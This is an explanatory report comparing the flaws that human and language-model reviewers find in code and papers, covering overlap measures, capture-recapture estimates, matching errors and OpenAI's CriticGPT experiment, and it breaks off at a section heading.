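# Do human and language-model reviewers find the same flaws in code and scientific papers?

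## Human and model reviewers, and why overlap matters

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. In scientific peer review, other researchers in the field read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Both serve largely to catch mistakes, and until a few years ago people did almost all of the reading. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now review code and papers too, often alongside a person. The value of adding a model's review depends on whether it finds flaws that people miss or mostly those they would have found anyway.

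### How people review code and papers

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page that shows the altered lines. Colleagues comment on them, the developer replies or revises, and someone with authority over the project merges the change or rejects it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that this arrangement worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research repositories, about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI authorship receive a formal review from a human other than the author.

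A journal editor sends a scientific paper to a few specialists, who write reports for the editor and the authors. The big computer science conferences do the same for full papers, on a much larger scale. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers in 2026. Some reviewers had submitted papers themselves, and the conference required them to serve. Above them, 1,728 area chairs supervised the reviewing of individual papers and recommended decisions.

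### What a model reviewer does

A model reviewer is a language model, with or without tools, asked to find flaws in code or a paper. In the simplest case, a person pastes in the text and asks the model to list any errors in it. Working systems add several steps.

GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot code review, retrieves other parts of the project around the changed lines and reads linked bug reports and requests, so it can detect code that looks reasonable alone but does not do what the project needs. It comments on ranges of lines, often with a suggested fix. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026) reports an average of about 5.1 comments per review, with no comments in 29% of reviews.

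The AI conference AAAI ran an equivalent system for papers on its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes five passes over each paper, with separate instructions for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to test calculations in the evaluation and correctness passes, and search the web for earlier work in the significance pass. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. The finished review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score.

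Such choices limit what a model reviewer can find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave three models the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and any submitted code for papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, but told them to raise at most five points per paper. The human reviews of the same papers contained 8.8 points on average. A model that could name more than five flaws would have to leave some out.

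### Flaws, criticisms and false alarms

A flaw, in what follows, is a real defect: a bug in a program, or in a paper a wrong step in a proof or a missing control. A criticism is one point in a review, directed at one aspect of the work. The two come apart easily, as a small piece of code can show. One of the Copilot comments that GitHub displays warns of a loop that could run forever when a server refuses a request. This Python function has the same fault in simplified form:

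```python
def fetch(url):
    while True:
        r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
        if r.status_code != 429:
            return r
        time.sleep(int(r.headers.get("Retry-After", 0)))
```

Status code 429 means "too many requests", and the `Retry-After` field gives the time to wait before trying again. If the server keeps returning 429, the loop never ends. The function also crashes if the server puts a date in that field instead of a number of seconds, as web servers may do.

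Suppose these are the only two flaws, and a reviewer makes three criticisms: the loop may never end, the function crashes if the field is missing, and `r` is a poor variable name. The first is correct. The code substitutes zero for a missing field, so the second is a false alarm, which is a reported flaw that does not exist. Many papers call this a hallucinated bug. The third is a nitpick, true but too minor to matter.

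Recall is the share of the known flaws that a reviewer reports, here one of two. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are valid, here one in three if only real defects count as valid and two in three if any true remark does. Readers therefore need to know which standard was used to interpret a precision figure.

In papers, it is harder to tell a flaw from a matter of taste. Kim, Yoon and colleagues print some criticisms of a paper on a faster way to simulate molecular motion. A human reviewer wanted the paper to include a comparison with an established simulation method, or at least mention one. A model reviewer objected that a central matrix calculation could fail when the simulation's reference states became too similar, citing a passage from the submitted source code and the software library's documentation. Both points may be valid, and neither reviewer would have covered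 the other's. To assess such cases, Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked specialists to judge first whether a criticism was correct, and only then whether it was significant.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps only with flaws that the first one missed. If the second reviewer of the function above also reports only the endless loop, the crash on dates stays in the program. A second reviewer who reports only the crash has the same recall, one half, but the pair then finds both flaws.

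Overlap matters even when both reviewers are good. Suppose a change has ten flaws and two reviewers each find eight. If they miss the same two, the second reviewer adds nothing, but if they miss different ones, together they find all ten. Each reviewer's recall is 80% in both cases, so individual recall can't distinguish them. The difference is the number of joint misses, the real flaws that both reviewers fail to report. Two good reviewers with many joint misses find few more flaws than one would alone.

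The second reading also creates work, since somebody must check its false alarms even when its correct findings are all repeats. Repeats are still useful because a criticism that both reviewers raise is more likely to be right, although their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How far human reviewers agree with one another

Human reviewers also differ from one another, so a difference between a human review and a model review means little without knowing how much two human reviews would differ. The best-known evidence comes from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, which twice had separate committees judge the same submissions. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed.

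In 2014 the organisers split the reviewers at random into two groups and had both groups review the same 10% or so of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The 2021 organisers repeated the test on a larger scale, without telling the committees that a second copy of the paper was under review. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses 882 papers from that round.

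| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

A different set of reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The committees still agreed well above chance. If decisions had been random at the 2021 acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the papers, but they disagreed on only 23.0%. In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews looked more favourable, which may have increased the disagreement.

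To find the source of the inconsistency in the reviewers' scores, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum, *y* = *f* + *b* + *e*, where *f* is the part of the paper's quality that reviewers agree on, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The fitted variances of *f* and *e* were almost equal, at 1.28 and 1.27. So after adjusting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. Some of this is expected, since reviewers judge novelty as well as rigour.

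None of these figures measures whether the committees found the same flaws. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs responsible for the 203 papers with split verdicts what had happened, and got answers on 99. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Other splits came from different views of how serious a limitation was or how much the contribution was worth. For two papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. In other cases, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work. Only these last cases are direct evidence that the committees found different flaws, and Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report how many there were.

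Agreement on the verdict is also a poor guide to whether reviewers found the same flaws. Two committees can reject the same paper, one over a missing experiment and the other over a faulty proof. Kim, Yoon and colleagues make this objection to the many studies that grade model reviewers by how well their scores or accept-or-reject recommendations match those of humans. Agreement doesn't make a verdict right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that selected papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent.

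One result from the 2021 experiment bears more directly on whether reviewers find the same flaws. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The committees still agreed more than random flagging would predict, since that would have produced less than one shared paper on average. However, an ethics flag is only a rough stand-in for a flaw, because it marks a whole paper and reviewers were unsure what deserved one.

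### How widely model reviewers are in use

Model review of code is already routine. GitHub said in March 2026 that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Other companies sell similar tools. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents, in November.

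Much of the demand comes from the amount of code that models now write. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with a draft by an AI agent, up from 17% in March. That figure does not cover who reviewed the drafts. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) found in interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at one large software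 company that human reviewers were moving towards questions of design and intent.

Public records give a lower count of models reviewing models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and detected an AI review on 8.8% of them. Their method misses reviews that leave no recognisable signature, so the true number is higher. In most of the cases they found, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Shared blind spots would be most worrying in this arrangement, but the study did not measure how many flaws got through.

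Conferences and journals have been more cautious. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed their rules and found that they range from bans, as at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, to policies that mainly require disclosure. Official model reviews are still uncommon, but AAAI supplied one for each paper in full review, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing a model reviewer to assess soundness, and the language-processing conference EMNLP is testing several systems on its 2026 submissions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers for the 2025 ICLR conference did not support official AI-generated reviews.

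Unofficial use is far more common, but estimates vary. Over half of the roughly 1,600 researchers surveyed by the publisher Frontiers in 2025 had used AI in peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). Digital Scholarship's *Reviewers Increasingly Divided on the Use of Generative AI in Peer Review* (2025) gives a share of 32% from a survey by IOP Publishing, which covers the physical sciences. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports that only 348 of the 30,570 researchers it contacted replied, so the 32% is a rough estimate.

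ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer either to a rule that banned language models or to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule and 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model. The survey left out people whom the conference had already caught breaking the ban, so the second figure is probably too low. Reviewers mostly used models to edit their own text and understand the paper, which this report does not count as model reviewing. Still, 36.5% of reviewers under the looser rule admitted to at least one use that it forbade, such as asking a model for a paper's weaknesses.

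This complicates any comparison that treats recent conference reviews as human. Some of the criticisms in them may have come from a model, which would make people and models look more alike than they are.

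## How overlap between reviewers is measured

To say that a model raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, researchers must split both reviews into individual criticisms, decide which ones match, and choose which total to divide by. Different choices can produce very different percentages from the same two reviews. Even a carefully calculated percentage leaves out the flaws that both reviewers missed.

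### Splitting reviews and matching criticisms

A reviewer may put three objections in one paragraph or spread one over two, so researchers split reviews into separate points before comparing them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues split the human reviews by hand, following bullet points, paragraph breaks and words such as "First" and "Second". Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared GPT-4's comments with human reviews and also used GPT-4 to do the splitting. Two team members checked 639 reviews and found that 97.7% of the extracted points were correct and that GPT-4 had caught 96.0% of the points in the text.

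The way reviews are split into separate criticisms can change the measured overlap even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a human asks for a larger sample and a control group in one sentence, and the model asks only for the control group. If the human's sentence counts as two criticisms, the model has raised half of them. If it counts as one, the model has raised either all of it or none, depending on how strict the matching is.

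For the matching, Kim, Yoon and colleagues sort every pair of criticisms, one from each review, into four categories:

1. **Different target.** One reviewer criticises Figure 2 and the other criticises the sample size.
2. **Same target, different criticism.** Both criticise Figure 2, but one says the error bars are missing and the other says colour-blind readers cannot tell the lines apart.
3. **Same criticism, different evidence.** Both say the error bars are missing, but they cite different sentences of the methods section.
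4. **Same criticism, same evidence.** The two criticisms are near-paraphrases.

They count only the last two categories as a match. Counting any two criticisms with the same target as a match would have raised one model's coverage of a human reviewer's criticisms from 27% to 64%.

The stricter rule is better for measuring whether reviewers find the same flaws. In the `fetch` function shown earlier, the false alarm about a missing field and the real crash on dates concern the same line. If one reviewer raised the false alarm and another reported the crash, a study that matched comments by line number would count them as agreeing, even though they described different problems.

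### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a human makes ten criticisms of a paper, a model makes five, and two of them match one to one. The common measures then give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the human's criticisms by the model | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Coverage of the model's criticisms by the human | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| Jaccard index | 2 / 13 | 15% |
| Pairwise overlap | 2 / 50 | 4% |

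Suppose one reviewer makes 10 criticisms, another makes 5, and 2 appear in both lists. Coverage, which Liang and colleagues call the hit rate, is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that the other also raises. Here it is 20% for the first reviewer's list and 40% for the second's, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose list is the denominator. The Jaccard index treats the reviewers alike by dividing the shared criticisms by all the distinct criticisms in the two lists (2/13, or 15%). Liang and colleagues also report the overlap coefficient, which divides the shared number by the length of the shorter list (40%), and the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared number by the sum of the two lengths (27%).

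Pairwise overlap is the share of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each review, that match. This definition usually produces a low figure, even when the reviewers agree completely. Two identical reviews with ten distinct criticisms each form 100 pairs, of which only ten match, so their overlap is 10%.

The same data set can yield a very low overlap figure or a moderate one, depending on the measure. Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that 5.1% of the pairs of human and model criticisms match, yet a single model review covers 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms. Coverage is higher partly because each human criticism can match any criticism in the model review. Model reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average, and 4.2 chances at 5.1% each come to about 21%. Different averaging probably explains the rest of the gap. The coverage figure is an average over papers, while the pairwise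 figure pools the pairs from all papers, which gives more influence to very long reviews, such as one human review with 72 criticisms.

Coverage is more useful than pairwise overlap for measuring what a second reviewer adds. Pairwise overlap describes how alike two randomly chosen criticisms are, so it is badly wrong to read an overlap of 5% as meaning that 95% of the model's review was new.

### Joint misses

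All these measures compare what the reviewers wrote. Suppose now that a program has exactly 100 flaws, and that a human reviewer finds 40 of them and a model finds 60. These totals leave the overlap open. Three of the possibilities are:

| | Low overlap | Middle | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Found by the human only | 28 | 16 | 4 |
| Found by the model only | 48 | 36 | 24 |
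| Found by neither (joint misses) | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Coverage of the human's finds by the model | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Jaccard index | 14% | 32% | 56% |

In each column, the number of flaws both reviewers miss equals the number both find only because the human's 40 and the model's 60 happen to add up to 100. The human adds 28 flaws to the model's 60 when overlap is low, but only four when it is high.

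The middle column is what independence would produce. If the human is no more and no less likely to find a flaw that the model has found, the human finds 40% of the model's 60 flaws, which is 24. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(human misses) × P(model misses) + covariance

Here the human misses 60% of the flaws and the model misses 40%, so the product of their miss rates is 0.24. The covariance is the true rate of joint misses minus this product. It is −0.12 in the low-overlap column, zero in the middle column, and +0.12 in the high-overlap column. A positive covariance means that the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

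Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain where the covariance comes from. They give each flaw *i* a difficulty for each detection method, defined as the probability that the method misses that flaw. For a human and a model, these difficulties are θ_H(*i*) and θ_M(*i*). If the reviewers work separately, so that one reviewer's success on a particular flaw doesn't affect the other's, the probability that both miss flaw *i* is θ_H(*i*) × θ_M(*i*). Averaged over all flaws, this product equals the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties.

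Reviewers can work in complete isolation and still miss the same flaws. Suppose half the flaws are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 90% of them. Each reviewer then misses 50% of the flaws overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 25% of the flaws. They would actually both miss 41%, the average of 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.9. If instead the flaws that were obvious to the human were subtle to the model, and vice versa, both would miss only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

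Some flaws are likely to be hard for both people and models to find. A bug that depends on the settings of a server outside the project leaves little trace in the code under review, and a failed experiment left out of a paper leaves little trace in the text. Liang and colleagues found a pattern that fits a positive covariance. In reviews from *Nature* and related journals, GPT-4 raised 11% of the points that only one human reviewer had made, 21% of those that two had made, and 32% of those that three or more had made. However, nobody had verified that these criticisms described real flaws.

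Littlewood and colleagues conclude from the model that using the same method twice never finds more flaws than independence would predict, and finds fewer whenever some flaws are harder to find than others. A second run of the same language-model reviewer should therefore find fewer flaws than its recall suggests. They also conclude that if two methods would leave equally many flaws when each is used twice, using each once leaves fewer, unless exactly the same flaws are hard to find with both. That favours pairing a human with a language model over using either twice, provided that they are about equally good. When one is much better, using it twice can still find more flaws than the mixed pair.

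The paper illustrates the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students who had trained either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it examined two programs, each with eight planted flaws. The analysis covers 27 checkers and 36 testers. Some flaws were far harder for one group to find. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed the same flaw in the second program. Littlewood and colleagues used the miss rates for each flaw to calculate how many flaws different pairs would miss.

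| Share of flaws missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| The same mixed pair, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance was slightly positive for the first program (+0.004) and negative for the second (−0.038). In both programs, a mixed pair missed fewer flaws than two people using the same method, so a mixed pair can be the better choice even when the covariance is above zero. Eight flaws per program are too few to establish whether the covariance is positive or negative. The experiment shows that negative covariance can occur when reviewers look for flaws in different ways, but all the reviewers were human, so separate evidence is needed on whether it occurs between people and language models.

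The same equations work if each flaw is weighted by the damage it does. Littlewood and colleagues weight faults by how often they make a program fail, because a method that finds many small faults may barely improve reliability. Two reviewers could miss few of the same flaws, but those few could be serious.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

In ordinary reviewing, nobody knows the total number of flaws, so the number of joint misses is unknown too. Capture-recapture is an attempt to estimate it from the overlap. Biologists use the method to count animals. They catch and mark *n*₁ animals, release them, and later catch *n*₂, of which *m* carry a mark. If the marked share of the second catch equals the marked share of the whole population, then *m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and the population is

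*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The two reviewers correspond to the two catches, and a flaw that both report counts as a recapture. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same formula for two proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Researchers first applied it to software inspection, the formal reading of code and design documents, in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

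*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the formula for *N* from the four groups of flaws in the example above. If the reviewers find flaws independently, the number that neither found equals the number that only the first found, times the number that only the second found, divided by the number that both found. Adding the sizes of the other three groups gives the formula.

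In the example, *n*₁ × *n*₂ is 40 × 60 = 2,400. Dividing by 12, 24 and 36 shared flaws gives estimates of 200, 100 and 67. The truth is 100 each time, so the method is right only in the middle column, where the finds are independent. The estimates of joint misses are worse still:

| | Low overlap | Middle | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True joint misses | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Estimated joint misses | 112 | 24 | 3 |

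The estimated number of flaws falls as the true number rises. A team that trusted the estimate would stop reviewing in the high-overlap case, where the most flaws remain. High agreement between a human and a model may mean that they have found nearly everything or that they share blind spots, and the formula gives a low estimate of the remaining flaws either way.

With only two reviewers, no formula can correct the method without an outside assumption. Two reviews supply three counts (flaws found by both, by the first only and by the second only), but there are four unknowns: the total number of flaws, each reviewer's recall and the covariance. El-Emam and Laitenberger tested six estimators in simulated inspections of code with 30 flaws and preferred a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples. In the example, its estimates are 191, 99 and 67, so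 it does not correct for dependence.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents with known defects. The inspectors were software professionals at a NASA centre, and the researchers combined their individual results into every possible team of two or more. As expected, the estimates were generally too low. No estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, the best one had a median error of more than 27%. Estimators that allow some flaws to be harder to find than others did well with four or five inspectors, because the extra inspectors supply the extra counts they need.

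A wrong estimate can sometimes support the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors have found 20, and an organisation that wants to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the inspectors have met the target either way. Such an estimate is little help when the aim is to learn how many flaws a human and a model both missed.

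### What distorts measured overlap

Longer reviews match more of another reviewer's criticisms, even when their individual criticisms are no better. If each criticism in one review has an independent 3% chance of matching any given criticism in the other, a review with 11 criticisms covers 28% of the other reviewer's list on average, and one with 36 covers 67%. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found these lengths in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, where they extracted a median of 11 concerns per human review and 36 per GPT-5 review. To correct for length, they cut each review down to the number of weaknesses that an average human reviewer of the same paper had listed, and averaged the coverage over every possible selection of that size. GPT-5 covered far more of the human concerns than another human did before the correction, but the two were comparable after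 it.

Liang and colleagues used a different control when they compared human reviewers with each other. They kept only the first *N* comments from one human, where *N* was the number of comments GPT-4 made on the same paper. This is less neutral than a random selection, because reviewers often put their main objections first. In the same data, comments from the first quarter of a human review were the most likely to match one of GPT-4's. Dropping the later comments could therefore make two human reviewers look more alike, although Liang and colleagues report similar results without the control.

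Vague comments are also more likely to match. "The method needs testing on more data" applies to most machine learning papers, so a model can sometimes match a human reviewer by writing it without reading the paper. To measure how much overlap comes from such remarks, Liang and colleagues shuffled the reviews, pairing the human review of one paper with GPT-4's review of another. For the *Nature* family, they shuffled only within the same journal and broad subject, and average coverage fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For the machine learning conference ICLR, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. Generic remarks therefore explain little of the agreement in either set, though they explain more at ICLR, where the papers are more alike.

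A shuffled baseline detects only comments that would fit another paper. A model could attach a standard complaint to terms from a paper's abstract, and the resulting comment would match few reviews of other papers, so the baseline would miss it. The baseline is also not the same as independence in the joint-miss formula. Two careful reviewers who work independently will find many of the same real flaws because each finds a large part of them, but their shuffled overlap will still be close to zero.

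### Errors in the matching

Human experts can't compare tens of thousands of pairs of comments, so the large studies use a language model to match them, which also makes errors. Liang and colleagues found GPT-4 too lenient at first, so they had it rate the similarity of each match from 5 to 10 and kept only ratings of 7 or more. GPT-4 then found 87.8% of the matches that human judges identified in 12,035 pairs, but 22% of the matches it reported were wrong. The human judges agreed with one another on 89.8% of a smaller sample, so some of these cases were open to dispute.

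Kim, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to match criticisms and tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised 61 of 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and correctly rejected 91 of 94 non-matches, a specificity of 96.8%. Because most pairs of criticisms do not match, even this low error rate on non-matches can produce more false matches than true ones. If 20 of 1,000 pairs truly matched, the model would recognise about 17 of them and wrongly accept about 31 of the other 980. The apparent overlap would be nearly 5%, when the true figure is 2%.

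The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, reverses this calculation. The apparent rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the non-matching rate times the chance of a false match. Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (apparent + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the rates above, an apparent overlap of 5% becomes 0.018 / 0.839, or about 2%. If the apparent rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which Kim, Yoon and colleagues set to zero. In their data, the correction lowered the pairwise overlap between humans and models from 7.5% to 5.1%, and between different human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4%.

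The corrected figures depend on only three false matches among 94 pairs, so a small change in that number would change them considerably. The corrected overlap between humans and models would be 2.7% if the matcher had made five such errors, and 7.5% if it had made one. The published 95% confidence interval for this overlap is 0.3% to 9.0%, and the interval for human pairs is zero to 7.7%, so the pairwise figures can't show whether human-model pairs or human pairs overlap more.

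The correction also assumes that the matcher is equally accurate on the test pairs and on the full data. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call this plausible but untested for pairs of two human criticisms, which the test set did not include. Both criticisms had the same target in 29% of the non-matching test pairs (27 of 94), but in only about 16% of the non-matching pairs in the full comparison of humans and models. A matcher is presumably most likely to make mistakes on such pairs. If this one does, the correction subtracts too much.

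Coverage needs its own correction because each comparison can produce a false match. At a false-match rate of 3.2% per pair, a human criticism that truly matches none of four model criticisms still has about a 12% chance of being counted as covered. Longer reviews raise that chance further.

### The data that would answer the question

A list of verified flaws avoids most of these difficulties if it records whether each flaw was found by both reviewers, only the human, only the model, or neither. Counting the flaws in each group gives each reviewer's recall, the coverage in both directions and the covariance. A flaw might be verified by a test that fails because of the bug, or by an author's admission that a proof step is wrong. False alarms need a separate count because the list includes only real flaws.

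The reviewers must also work separately. If the human reads the model's comments first, the two will report more of the same flaws, whether or not they have the same blind spots.

The list of flaws also has to be long. In the example with 100 flaws, independent reviewers would usually have between 19 and 29 flaws in common, so an overlap of 12 or 36 would be clear evidence of dependence. With ten flaws, of which the human finds four and the model six, independent reviewers could easily have one, two, three or all four in common. A study with a handful of flaws per program or paper therefore has to combine results from many programs or papers to support any conclusion about the flaws both reviewers miss.

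The flaws that neither human nor model reviewers find are the hardest to count. Experimenters can count them by planting the flaws themselves, but Briand and colleagues cite an old objection from software testing that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Experimenters can instead use natural flaws discovered after review, but that leaves out any that are still undiscovered.

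## Experiments with known bugs in code

In 2024, OpenAI ran the best-known experiment with planted bugs in code, comparing paid programmers with a model it called CriticGPT. Researchers have since tested much stronger models on larger sets of known bugs, but few have had people review the same code.

### A forerunner with flawed summaries

OpenAI first tried the idea on prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written criticisms. They then asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

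Labellers with this help listed about 50% more flaws. A longer list could contain more bad criticisms, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid, 73% without help and 71% with it.

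Most of the criticisms on the assisted lists came from the model. Assisted labellers adopted about as many of the model's criticisms as unassisted labellers wrote, so they must have added only about half as many of their own. The model may already have raised the rest of what they would have written alone, or they may have searched less hard once they had something to submit. The later experiments on code have the same ambiguity.

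### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Companies train chatbots partly by paying people to rate their answers, then adjusting the model to produce highly rated answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards buggy code when raters overlook the mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help the raters. CriticGPT takes a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short piece of Python, and writes a review that quotes passages of the code and comments on each one.

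Training it required code with known bugs, so contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle ones. The paper illustrates this with a function that should return *n* separate empty lists:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the last line to `return [[]] * n`. The result looks the same when printed, but all *n* elements are the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all.

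The contractor then described the bug as if reporting it in code review and ran an existing model critic on the altered code. OpenAI asked for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. It did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find.

Next, the contractor compared four reviews of the altered code without being told where each came from. Three were written by models, and the fourth was made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each review from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, omitted any serious problem, or contained a nitpick or a false alarm, and also scored its overall quality. OpenAI used the overall scores to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a review, and then used reinforcement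 learning to adjust the critic so that its reviews earned higher predicted ratings.

The finished system also searches among several possible reviews. It forces the critic to begin a quoted passage, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest predicted ratings, and extends each of those in four new ways. After four rounds it has 28 candidates, and it picks the one with the highest value of

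score = predicted rating + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose one review has a predicted rating of 2.0 and three quoted passages, and another has 1.7 and five. With λ = 0.1 the shorter review scores higher, 2.3 to 2.2, and with λ = 0.2 the longer one does, 2.7 to 2.6. Raising λ therefore produces longer reviews, which catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and false alarms. The main version of CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

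### How the critic compared with paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. McAleese and colleagues compared their reviews with the models' reviews on two sets of code, one with bugs that contractors had inserted and one with bugs that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. The raters saw a description of the known bug, did not know who had written each review, and never rated their own.

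On the inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. The paper gives the catch rates only in a bar chart. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on this set. On ChatGPT's own bugs, the preferences were weaker:

| Comparison on ChatGPT's own bugs | Preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
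|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still lie above 50%. The first and last rows can be confused because they are similar. The paper's abstract gives 63% as the preference for model reviews over human ones, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the same figure for CriticGPT over ChatGPT.

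McAleese and colleagues say the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. They add that the contractors sometimes did not know a particular Python library and that some of the bugs were hard. The researchers did not cut the reviews to equal length, so part of the models' lead may come from writing more. The contractors were typical of OpenAI's raters, and the researchers say that some people could surely outperform the models.

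The models' reviews contained many more nitpicks and false alarms than the human reviews. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rate "quite high". Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms than the model alone but more than people alone. The evidence on false alarms is less firm than the evidence on catches, because raters agreed much less about whether a review contained a false alarm than about whether it caught the known bug.

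In a separate test, critiques from an early version of the critic model did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy in deciding which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code.

### Answers that people had rated flawless

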